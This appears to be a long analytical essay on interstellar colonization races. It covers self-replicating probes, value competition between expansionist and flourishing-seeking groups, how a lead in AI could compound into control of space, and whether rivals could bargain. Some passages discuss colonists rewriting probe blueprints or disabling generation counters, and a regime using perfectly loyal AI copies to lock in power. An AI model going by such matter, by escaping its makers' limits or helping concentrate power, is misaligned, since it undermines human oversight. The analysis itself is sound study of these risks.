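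Whether skipping checks helps a lineage stay ahead also depends on which faults the checks would have caught. If unchecked faults made half of the new colonies fail at once but left the others undamaged, a colony in the example could compensate by staying 71 days longer to launch twice as many probes. That delay is much shorter than a year of tests during which growth stops, so the lineage that skipped the tests would stay ahead.

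If faults pass to the next generation, a hasty lineage that lost 5% of its function at each hop would break down after 45 hops, about 4,500 light years from home. Its lead by then would be at most 45 years, and the careful lineage would take everything beyond. A lineage that fully tested its machines only at every tenth stop, and restored them to their original quality each time, would lose a tenth of a year per hop and never fall below 60% quality. The frontier should favour this kind of compromise, in which probes fail often but faults do not build up.

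Hasty lineages therefore do best where hops are short and numerous, checks are weak, and undetected changes make probes faster without making them less able to copy themselves. These conditions are all more likely inside a galaxy than between galaxies. If a group sends probes straight to their final galaxies, with one or two hops each, a year of tests at every stop adds only a year or two to a journey of perhaps a billion years. A tiny gain in speed would make up for that delay.

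Such a group has a stronger reason to hurry before launch, because once probes stop getting faster, each month of testing gives a rival an extra month. But if the group launched an untested design, its probes would faithfully copy the flaws into every galaxy they reached.

### Changes that somebody makes on purpose

Error correction protects the blueprint from accidental changes, but it does not stop colonists from rewriting it deliberately. They can edit the file, calculate a new checksum and build probes that copy the new version as reliably as the old one. The launching group could add a digital signature that only it can produce, but colonists who control their own factories can build probes that never check the signature. Hanson's prediction does not depend on copying errors, because his model already lets colonists' values change.

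Colonists might have good reasons to change the design, such as finding a better engine or concluding that their orders make no sense at their target. Engineers can aim to make a probe faster, while random copying errors would almost never improve such a complex machine. Where colonists redesign their probes, selection could therefore act much sooner than copying errors alone would allow.

A launching group could try to keep its probes true to their design by making them unable to learn after launch. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben proposed fixing the connection strengths in a robot's neural network so that it cannot learn while it works. That might suit a machine building a base on the Moon, but a probe arriving in an unexplored galaxy might need to learn a great deal, and without that ability it would lose targets to rivals that can learn.

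Another option is to limit the number of generations. Human cells stop dividing after roughly 50 divisions because the caps on their chromosomes get shorter each time. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a similar counter for machines, but finds that such counters are vulnerable to runaway growth, as in cancer, where cells rebuild their caps and keep dividing. The problem would be worse in a race. A limit of 50 hops of 100 light years each would end a lineage after 5,000 light years, leaving the rest of the galaxy to any colony that disabled its counter.

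Direct launch avoids much of this because it leaves later colonists little to gain. If the first generation of probes is already on its way to nearly every reachable galaxy, colonists who redesign their probes can change what happens in their own galaxy but will find few others unclaimed.

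## Can those who value more than expansion keep up?

Even if a group's probes copied themselves perfectly, rivals with different aims could beat them to most targets. Suppose one group wants to fill the galaxies it reaches with worthwhile lives and another wants only to expand. If wanting nothing else makes the second group faster, the first will have few galaxies to fill.

Carlsmith thinks people often conflate two worries about such races. The first is that a race will leave everyone worse off than some available alternative, as when rivals burn the commons though all of them would rather have kept the fuel. The second is that some values are bound to lose, even if nobody wastes anything. Carlsmith is optimistic about preventing many losses of the first kind, because rivals who foresee a shared loss all have a reason to agree to avoid it. An agreement helps much less when one side's values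 give it an advantage, because that side has no reason to give it up.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The hope that values make no difference to who wins is named after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. The argument shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in that game, and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

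In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems with other aims. He assumes that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain about as much. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible competes with a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally made from them.

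Christiano expects a group that cares less about the distant future than its rivals to end up with less influence over it, but treats this as a one-time disadvantage. Wei Dai replied that a one-time disadvantage could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. In a probe race, Dai's objection is strong as long as extra resources make probes faster. A group that used 1% of its resources to improve its members' lives before launching would fall about as far behind as the weaker side in the earlier example, which landed 3,800 years late after a million light years. Once both sides fly at the speed limit, the disadvantage almost disappears. Launching 1% fewer probes than an otherwise equal rival would leave the group with 49.7% of the targets instead of 50%.

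Dai also doubted that people could always copy a strategy, because they might not understand it.

### Why Locusts are hard to bargain with

Locust-like values are Carlsmith's main example of an advantage that others cannot copy. Carlsmith imagines Locusts that reach a galaxy and burn it as fast as they can to travel 1% faster to the next one. Colonizers who wanted the galaxy for people, or even for paperclips, would destroy what they came for if they did the same, while the Locusts lose nothing because they have no other use for it.

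The example works only for fairly slow probes. A probe already travelling faster than about 0.99c could not go 1% faster, however much its makers burned. The example also requires a next galaxy that nobody has claimed yet, and direct launches would leave few of those. The danger is therefore much greater with many hops than with one.

Suppose two groups are about to burn half of their resources in a contest, and a treaty would let both keep that half. A group that wants to make paperclips would sign, because it could turn the resources it saved into more paperclips. Locusts, which want only to consume resources, would gain nothing from saving them. Carlsmith expects the same problem in arms races, because Locusts would be happy to build weapons, and compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard.

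Other groups may still be able to make deals with Locusts that care only about expansion. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, these Locusts have no further use for their stars, so they might promise the stars to another group in exchange for help expanding. That group would need some way to enforce the promise.

It is unclear whether anyone would ever have the Locusts' values. Carlsmith concedes that they are the most awkward rival chosen from all possible ones, and that real competition might never produce them. A world of Locusts might not be worthless. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great many conscious beings. Carlsmith still finds a very bad outcome plausible enough to think that the best futures require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating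 agents with locust-like values. But Carlsmith also worries that the power needed to enforce such a ban could lead to tyranny or stagnation. One person who replied to the talk estimated the expected loss from leaving Locusts alone at only about 20%, assuming that defence probably has the advantage in space.

### Expanding first and building later

In 2012, in response to Hanson's model, Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to turn stars into homes for many people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start building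 good lives. The two groups would then divide the universe about evenly, and if nothing were wasted, this would be worth about half as much as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

A Eudaimonian probe differs from a Locust probe only in carrying instructions for what to do afterwards. Both need a capable AI, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might add a billionth to this, or one gigabyte per exabyte. Engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment could weigh orders of magnitude more than the data store, so the instructions might slow the probe by only about a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, or less than four light-days. Chance differences in dust and the spacing of stars would matter far more.

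In an endless universe, the Eudaimonians would eventually lose nearly everything even with a penalty that small. The table assumes that the two groups start 10 light years apart. Directly away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians have a 10-light-year lead, and the last column gives the distance at which the Locusts overtake them.

| Speed penalty | Distance lost over 10 billion light years | Where the Locusts overtake |
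|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 10 trillion light years |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light years | 10 billion light years |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light years | 10 million light years |
| 1 in a thousand | 10 million light years | 10,000 light years |

With Shulman's penalty, the Locusts would have to travel about 600 times the distance to the edge of the reachable universe to catch up with the Eudaimonians. But the limited size of the universe protects the Eudaimonians only if the penalty is no more than about one part in a billion. At one part in a million, the Locusts would arrive first at almost every galaxy.

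If probes fly directly to their final galaxies, the Eudaimonians can easily make up for a larger penalty by putting slightly more energy into each probe, since launches use only a tiny share of the resources they will gain. If the frontier advances in many hops, the fastest colonies already use everything they have to keep moving, so there is no surplus to make up for the penalty. More hops would also give the instructions more chances to change, although Shulman expects error correction to prevent nearly all accidental changes.

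Shulman then considered what the Locusts would do behind the frontier. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes and send advice that made the frontier a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would copy this work as long as it noticeably increased speed, but would stop well before the last galaxies filled up, because fewer and fewer future colonies could benefit.

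Colonies behind the frontier can help it only during a catch-up window, because their advice cannot travel faster than light. If the frontier crosses a 100,000-light-year galaxy at 0.88c, a message from the starting point must leave within about 13,600 years to reach it before the crossing ends. At 0.99c the limit is about 1,000 years. Even if a Eudaimonian colony used all its starlight for the race for 13,600 years, it would lose only about a millionth of what a star like the Sun radiates in its lifetime. If the frontier travels 10 billion light years at 0.99c, the limit is about 100 million years, or 1% of the star's life. Colonies that could burn whole stars quickly might lose far more.

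### Can a lineage stay patient?

Hanson replied that Shulman's plan could work for a group that controls a large share of the frontier at the start, if it first competes as aggressively as everyone else. The group could then use its territory once the colonies there had fallen too far behind to affect the race, though Hanson said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

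The plan requires more self-control as the number of hops grows. Suppose the Eudaimonians want 90% of their lineages to keep racing to the end, and each colony has the same chance of giving up early to enjoy what it has. With two hops, that chance can be as high as 5%. With 30 hops it must stay below about 0.35%, and with a thousand hops below about one in 10,000. A colony that gave up could still fill its own star system with good lives, but the Locusts would take the targets it would have claimed next.

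Another commenter asked why anyone would pay to send happiness to distant galaxies when the senders would get nothing back. Shulman thought the Locusts would have more trouble finding backers, because launching the first probes takes a huge effort and few people would support replication for its own sake. He added that probes that build something afterwards could also provide defence against aliens, send back scientific information or, within our galaxy, slowly ship material home. The commenter doubted that material would be shipped home but found the other two benefits plausible, and added that investors might pay for private digital paradises, some of which could contain suffering.

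### Values that cannot wait

The Eudaimonians can postpone their aims because those aims concern only the end result. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that "values" can also mean ways of living, such as the customs of a traditional culture. A group that cares how it behaves along the way cannot copy a ruthless rival without giving up some of what it values.

Carlsmith lists several such disadvantages. A group may refuse to lie or steal, or it may have frail biological humans to protect. It may insist that its descendants keep its values, while a rival skips that effort because it doesn't care what its descendants want. If expansion takes a single hop, most of these handicaps matter before launch, when rivals can still sabotage or deceive each other. They matter at every stop when there are many short hops, and the effort to preserve values could then become a large handicap. In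 the earlier example, a lineage that spent a year on checks at each 100-light-year hop fell a thousand years behind while crossing the galaxy.

The expansion itself might also cause suffering. One of Shulman's readers asked whether probes would be sentient, and whether running out of energy would feel to them like starving. In the worked example of a fast frontier, only one probe in 22,000 succeeds. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so whatever they felt would matter little compared with the lives that came later. The reader largely accepted this.

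That reply would not satisfy a group that mainly wants to prevent suffering. Will Aldred, a contributor to online discussions of the long-term future, thinks such a group has little chance of winning a colonization race against groups that are glad to create happy minds, unless it causes as much suffering as it hoped to prevent. The one exception he sees is that the group might trigger vacuum decay, which no rival could stop. One person who replied to Carlsmith put the chance that anyone in our universe could do this at around 40%. Aldred also thinks such groups might mostly cooperate, triggering vacuum decay only with a frequency that matches their best guess of how common values like theirs are in the universe.

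### Thinking before launching

A group can also fall behind because it wants to work out what is worth doing before it acts. Some philosophers call a period set aside for this a long reflection. According to *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred 2024), people first imagined it might last 10,000 years or more, but more recently they have taken seriously the idea that it could last only weeks, because fast AI systems would do most of the thinking.

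In an online debate about the welfare of AI systems, one participant guessed that engineers would learn to build near-light-speed probes before anyone had decided what to do with the universe. Each rival would have to launch as soon as its probes were ready, and the probes would carry values that their makers would probably have rejected after more thought. The race would also use up most of the computing power that could have gone into making that decision.

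Another participant objected that slightly faster probes launched a few years later could overtake those launched in a rush. This is true only until probes can't be made any faster. After that, each week spent thinking before launch gives a rival a week's lead.

The participant who raised the worry also listed reasons to doubt it. A group might have enough of a lead to afford a delay, and one that launched late would still get some of the universe. The rushed values might also be nearly right. If they were badly wrong, a small share used well could be worth more than a large share used badly. Suppose that rushing wins half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies but achieves only a fraction q of what the group would want on reflection. Waiting is then better if it wins more than

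10 billion × q

galaxies. If q is 50%, the group needs more than 5 billion galaxies to justify waiting, and if q is 1%, it needs more than 100 million. If only a very narrow range of outcomes is any good, q might be as low as one in a trillion, and a single galaxy would be enough.

One person who replied to Carlsmith counted the race to launch as a separate failure of strategy-stealing, and thought that without serious precautions it could destroy about as much value as Locusts would. Haste would put reflective groups at a disadvantage and make it harder to set up safeguards against Locusts and vacuum decay everywhere.

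Some of this loss might happen even without a race, because some groups may never stop to think anyway. In a conversation published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a lot of the value of cosmic resources is lost because people don't try very hard to reflect on how to use them.

Shulman's argument also implies that a careful group could launch first and think later. Its probes could carry instructions only to claim their targets and obey orders sent later, with no description of a good life. Because those orders can travel at the speed of light, the group can use the catch-up window to think. If probes fly at γ = 12, the group has about 350 years before orders to the far side of the Milky Way would arrive after the probes. The window is about 8,700 years for Andromeda and 3.5 million years for a galaxy a billion light years away.

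If the group took 10,000 years to decide, only probes bound for targets within about 3 million light years would land before their orders arrived. Those probes would have to hold their territory and wait, losing around a millionth of a Sun-like star's lifetime output. Even with cosmic expansion, orders sent at light speed 10,000 years later could still reach every galaxy the probes could.

This lets a group with good control of its probes reflect after launch with little loss. It would still have to hurry through whatever it needed to decide before launch, including how the probes should treat rivals and any minds they create. It would also need a transmitter powerful enough for its probes to detect from a billion light years away. If the probes spread by many short hops, the orders would reach later generations of colonists, who might have redesigned their machines to ignore them. With direct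 launches, fewer parties could interfere, but whoever controlled the transmitter and its codes at home could decide what happened in billions of galaxies.

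## Could a lead in AI become a permanent share of the universe?

A careful group can claim galaxies before deciding what to do with them, but only if it can launch. Several writers on AI think a lead of a few months in AI could make one country or company the only group able to launch.

In one proposed scenario, AI that can do research speeds up its own development, so the leader soon has better AI and robots than anyone else. The robots build more robots, and the leader's industry outgrows its rivals'. That industry spreads into space and takes most of the Sun's energy. The leader then launches its probes first, or stops anyone else from launching, and keeps whatever the probes claim.

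### How a head start compounds

Suppose that two groups' industries both double in size every D months, and that one started growing Δ months before the other. The leader has completed Δ/D more doublings, so its industry is larger by a factor of

R = 2^(Δ/D).

Carl Shulman gives the example of an economy that doubles every month. A group with a year's head start would be twelve doublings ahead, so its economy would be 4,096 times as large as its rival's. National economies now take about 30 years to double, and at that pace a year's head start would make an economy only about 2% larger.

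| Head start | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.002 | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.006 | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

The ratio lasts only while growth stays fast. If both groups' doubling time lengthens from a month to a year, the leader's advantage shrinks from 4,096-fold to twofold. If both then reach the same ceiling and stop growing, the advantage disappears.

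The leader can keep its lead by using it to take something its rival cannot get later. If both groups mine the same asteroids until none are left, a leader 4,096 times as large ends up with 99.98% of them. A lead disappears once both groups reach the same limit separately, such as the best possible robot design, but it can become permanent if they compete for a limited supply of something, such as the matter in the Solar System.

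### Does AI speed up AI research?

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had staff working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

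Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's main estimate of Anthropic's rate of model improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

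If a company doubled its pace while its rival's stayed the same, a six-month lead would grow within a year to 18 months of the rival's work. But METR studied one company, and rivals with similar tools would speed up too. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but this does not show that the speed-up helps the leader more than its rivals.

Leads in AI have often been short because rivals copy each other. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Under the formula, a four-month lead gives a 26% advantage if industry doubles every year and a 16-fold advantage if it doubles every month.

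Companies may get better at keeping secrets. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The largest leads would come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. One participant in an online debate estimated that a six-month lead during a fast explosion might equal having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But the participant expected rivals to have roughly equal AI once the software gains ran out. The lead would then matter only if the leader had already used it to build something.

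### Robots that build robots

Adding machines does not produce unlimited growth today, because people still have to run and repair them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that robots able to do nearly all human work would remove this limit, since they could mine the metal, build the factories and assemble more robots.

The speed of this process is a guess. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them are doing so at any time. Industry then doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot earns $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. They also note that a population of fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double its total mass in less than a week.

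With a year's head start, a leader's industry would be 1.3 times as large as its rival's at the first pace and 4 times as large at the second. If industry doubled every week, the leader's would be 4.5 quadrillion times as large. A leader that began with a billion tonnes of machines would then run out of material before its rival started, because a year of such growth would take more than all the planets contain.

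In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a single company that has the only advanced AI and has bought $1 trillion worth of factories and machines. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth. If the company's stock doubles every month, it will be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else's combined. If it doubles every year, as Davidson originally expected soon after AI could do everything people can, it will be worth only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that fast enough doubling was more plausible if a software explosion came first, but he still thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world.

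### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that outgrew all the others combined could dominate them without a war. Davidson's argument for this rests on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more workers, so it grows faster. He illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

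where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose the larger of two countries starts with twice the output of the smaller and grows by 2% in the first year, while the smaller grows by 1%. After 25 years the larger country has 3 times the output of the smaller, after 40 years 6 times, and after 49 years 51 times. In the fiftieth year its output becomes infinite, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

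Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, and the United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with each other and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country, or a group of allies, needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks an AI leader could reach that point, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has a quarter of the world economy, so its share cannot grow eightfold, but if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 8/11, or 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

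A leader that stopped trading would also lose essential supplies. No country makes every part of the most advanced computer chips. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the same share of the total. When economies double every few months, a short period of lower output might seem worth accepting for lasting dominance.

Davidson finds imitation a much harder objection to answer. Rivals can copy the leader's technology by buying a robot and taking it apart, while the leader has to discover it. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. Competing American companies would profit by selling AI services to a German factory, for example, and German machines would then build new robots that stay in Germany. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large,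 coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers this most likely if allied countries tried to outgrow authoritarian ones, or if a small group seized power and controlled the economy through obedient AI.

A reply on the forum LessWrong to *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less imitation, because once AI systems do all the secret work in a data centre, no human employee knows enough to leak it and a human spy has nowhere to work. It concludes that even a small nation could easily outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

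In the longer debate, the other side pointed to companies such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML keeps some of its knowledge on computers not connected to the internet, and some only in its engineers' heads. It could wait six months and sell to whoever came second. To avoid this, the leader would have to share its profits or spend months replacing ASML. The threat is strong if the leader's industry doubles every year, but much weaker if it doubles every month.

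Money might not buy a share of space either. One participant argued that a leader that wanted the stars for itself would refuse to sell anyone the machines needed to reach them. Countries that had grown rich by supplying the leader would then depend on its goodwill.

Davidson also considers whether a group of countries would worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Foreseeing this, the 51 might all prefer not to start. He doubts that this worry would hold back a country acting alone, because its government can stop its own citizens from splitting off.

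### When does a temporary lead feed itself?

RAND, an American research organization, has published a model that separates temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it. Once the leader's initial advantage has faded, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, the gaps change at the rates

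dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

The λ terms describe what each gap does on its own. Imitation makes them negative, so the gaps close. The term β measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, for example by supplying data, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. A lead dies out only if

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

In one of Sytsma's cases, both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Imitation outweighs reinforcement because the product of the λ terms, 0.0625, is greater than the product of β and ρ, 0.005. In another case, both λ terms are −0.2 but β and ρ are 0.9. The products are then 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead keeps growing, even though rivals copy the leader at nearly the same rate as in the first case. A lead can therefore keep growing without AI that improves itself, if use and quality reinforce each other strongly enough.

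Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The two sides converged in about a fifth of them, whether the initial advantage lasted three months or two years. A longer advantage mainly made the winners' leads larger. With a three-month advantage, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With a two-year advantage, it did so in 58% to 62%.

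These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for λₓ. He drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five eighths of the runs began with AI that widened its own lead, and these made up 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The model also keeps its constants fixed for 20 years, which leaves out the slowdown that would cancel a lead. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but stay finite. Even a finite gap could be decisive if it peaked when the leader began taking resources in space.

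The model's results also suggest that a follower should act early. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to restrict the leader's chips, supplies and growth. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of runs with it.

### Earth, the Sun or the galaxy?

Stone, who wrote the forum post about three stages of competition, expects the contest to end before anyone launches probes to other stars. In the first stage, one group might take control of the Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, one group might take control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, rivals compete for the galaxy. Stone thinks there is about a 70% chance that the long-term future is settled in the first stage, a 30% chance that it is settled in the second,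 and almost no chance that it is settled in the third.

These figures concern control by a single group. The interstellar race could still matter even if the chance of a single winner is near zero, because groups that each controlled part of the Sun's energy could stop one another from taking the whole galaxy and still divide it permanently.

How the 70% and 30% divide depends on how fast industry grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would give humanity 100 times as much energy as it uses now. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. If industry doubles every month, a group with a year's head start finishes that growth before its rival begins, and the contest may end on Earth. If industry doubles every year, the leader enters space only twice as large as its rival.

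Davidson reasons similarly about expansion into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would dwarf any economy on Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly all of that energy or only 60%. If everyone grew at the same rate until the resources ran out, the country would need a head start of about six doublings beyond its existing lead to reach 99%.

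But even a proportional division could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. In Davidson's example, the United States briefly has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it never expanded into space, other countries would eventually learn to make everything it makes, and its share would fall. But if it claimed 90% of the Solar System while it was ahead, its rivals could later match its technology without gaining those resources.

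Stone's case for the second stage depends on the estimate that a swarm grows eightyfold in its first four years, doubling about every eight months. Stone also shows a first mover with roughly five times its rival's energy near the end of construction. Under the formula, a lead that large requires a head start of about a year and a half.

The timeline is less well supported than it looks from these numbers. Stone expects someone to start a swarm between 2035 and 2060 and finish it in 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked where the range came from, Stone called it a subjective opinion, based on reworking Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation with other materials and construction times. Another commenter thought the timeline might be far too long. A colony of a million tonnes would need about 47 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury, which would take four years at one doubling a month.

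Heat is one reason to doubt a schedule that short, as the commenter recognized. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth of that turned into heat at the surface over four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 kelvin, hot enough to boil iron, to radiate it away. Mining many small, cold asteroids would avoid the problem, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

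A third commenter objected that most of the technology does not exist, and that small, poorly funded groups are working on the parts separately. The commenter also doubted that one group could keep control of machines across the Solar System while radiation kept damaging them. These problems could delay the second stage by decades. For the leader, the delay matters less than how fast the swarm grows once it starts, because the same head start gives a smaller advantage when doubling is slower. If the swarm doubles every eight months, a one-year lead gives the leader nearly three times its rival's capacity, which is a strong position but does not amount to control of the Sun.

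### From the Sun to the galaxies

A large share of the Sun's energy does not automatically bring the same share of the galaxies, because launching probes takes relatively little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion 1-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output, not counting the fuel needed for braking.

Armstrong and Sandberg's larger plan, with braking and spares, would take a complete swarm 2.3 hours if the probes had antimatter rockets. A rival with 1/4,096 of the swarm could do the same in about 13 months, and its probes would travel just as fast. If it also started a year late, it would reach each galaxy about two years after the leader. That is less than the five years a new colony would need to be protected against an equal landing force. A dominant leader would therefore have to outnumber its rival's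 probes or stop them from leaving. It could probably do either with thousands of times the rival's energy, but it might not be able to with only three times as much.

A scenario posted on LessWrong applies the same reasoning to two rival AI systems, one American and one Chinese. Their robot economies double at the same rate, but one starts earlier and the other may start with more robots. The two systems neither go to war nor merge. The system with more resources can launch sooner or put more fuel into each expedition.

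The scenario starts from Project Daedalus, a 1970s design for a fusion-powered starship. The ship weighed 54,000 tonnes, including 500 tonnes of payload, and would have flown past its target at 12% of the speed of light. If it had to stop, it could travel at only 6%. A rocket's speed grows with the logarithm of its starting mass divided by its payload, so doubling the launch mass raises 6% to only about 6.9%, but that still cuts the trip to Alpha Centauri from 72 years to 62. An AI whose industry doubles in less than a year would therefore arrive about nine years sooner by waiting for one more doubling. Both AI systems would build up their industry before launching, and the one with more industry would normally arrive first, as the richer side does in Sandberg's model.

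The weaker system's best chance is to keep its destination secret. In the scenario, it reaches the star Wolf 359, 7.9 light years away, while its rival takes other stars at similar distances. It could then use Wolf 359's resources to launch again, and the two might end up dividing the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict. The weaker system would have the advantage in reaching stars on the far side of Wolf 359. The post's example of a star it could reach first, Ross 154, is wrong because that star is about 15 light years from Wolf 359 but less than 10 from the Sun, where the stronger system still has its main base.

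Secrecy would also have to last a long time at these speeds. A ship travelling at 6% of the speed of light needs 131 years to reach Wolf 359, while one at 20% needs 39. The stronger system could learn the destination up to 90 years after the launch and still arrive first. The weaker one could get part of the galaxy this way only if its rival failed to watch the nearby stars or had already used up its resources elsewhere. Much faster ships would shorten the time the secret had to last, which would help the weaker side.

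### Could the winner's values last too?

Lock-in occurs when some group's control or values become very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to apply to territory in space. They argue that the first division of star systems could last indefinitely if the systems are easier to defend than to attack.

A country could hold territory permanently without its values lasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which expanded about fiftyfold between the 1500s and 1900 with the help of better weapons and is still powerful largely because of that land. But its rulers have included tsars, Communists and elected presidents, who used the land for very different ends. A country that won most of the galaxies could change in the same way, and its founders would then have secured the resources without deciding how they were used.

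AI might allow the founders to decide that as well. Rulers now depend on soldiers and officials who can change their minds and eventually die. An AI workforce could stay loyal much longer. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its workers with fresh copies. It could also use AI to identify dissenters, or people could alter their own minds so that they never questioned the regime's beliefs.

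MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend the work of Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman as the best extended discussion of lock-in. The three argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed description of almost any set of values without errors. Institutions run by AI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Many separate copies would protect the description from accidents. A government with no serious rivals would also face little danger of conquest.

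Lock-in would strengthen two weak points in the chain. First, Davidson's leader has to keep its technology from spreading, and obedient AI would make that effort easier to sustain. Second, distant colonists might rewrite their orders, but colonies run by copies of one loyal AI would be less likely to do so. Lock-in would also make early mistakes last. A regime that fixed its values during a few hurried months of AI competition could apply them to billions of galaxies long after anyone could persuade it to change.

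More than one group could use the same methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build their automated armies to obey a treaty, so that neither could break it even if both came to regret it. Rivals could use such a commitment to fix their shares of space before either was far enough ahead to take everything.

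## Could rivals agree not to race?

Rivals could gain by dividing the targets before anyone launches. Suppose that galaxies claimed in a hurry, with untested probes and unsettled aims, are worth only 80% as much as galaxies claimed after careful preparation. If group A expects to win 60% of the galaxies in a race, it expects 48% of the full value of all the galaxies, and group B expects 32%. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48% and 68% of the galaxies would leave both better off.

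Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain how rivals can fail to reach such a bargain. One obstacle is hidden information. The groups have to agree that A would win about 60%, but a weak group whose best plan depends on a secret list of targets cannot prove its strength without giving the list away. The other obstacle is that nobody can enforce the deal, so A could take its 60% and then use it to demand more.

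Even if A were sure to win every galaxy in a race, it would do better to give up as much as 20% of them for time to prepare, as long as B could force it to hurry. Once A could keep B from launching at all, it would have no reason to give up anything. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach while nobody knows who will lead. William MacAskill makes a similar point about rival AI projects in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, arguing that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true for people with ordinary wants, but a group that values every extra galaxy as much as the last would find the two equally good and would sign an agreement only to avoid haste or fighting.

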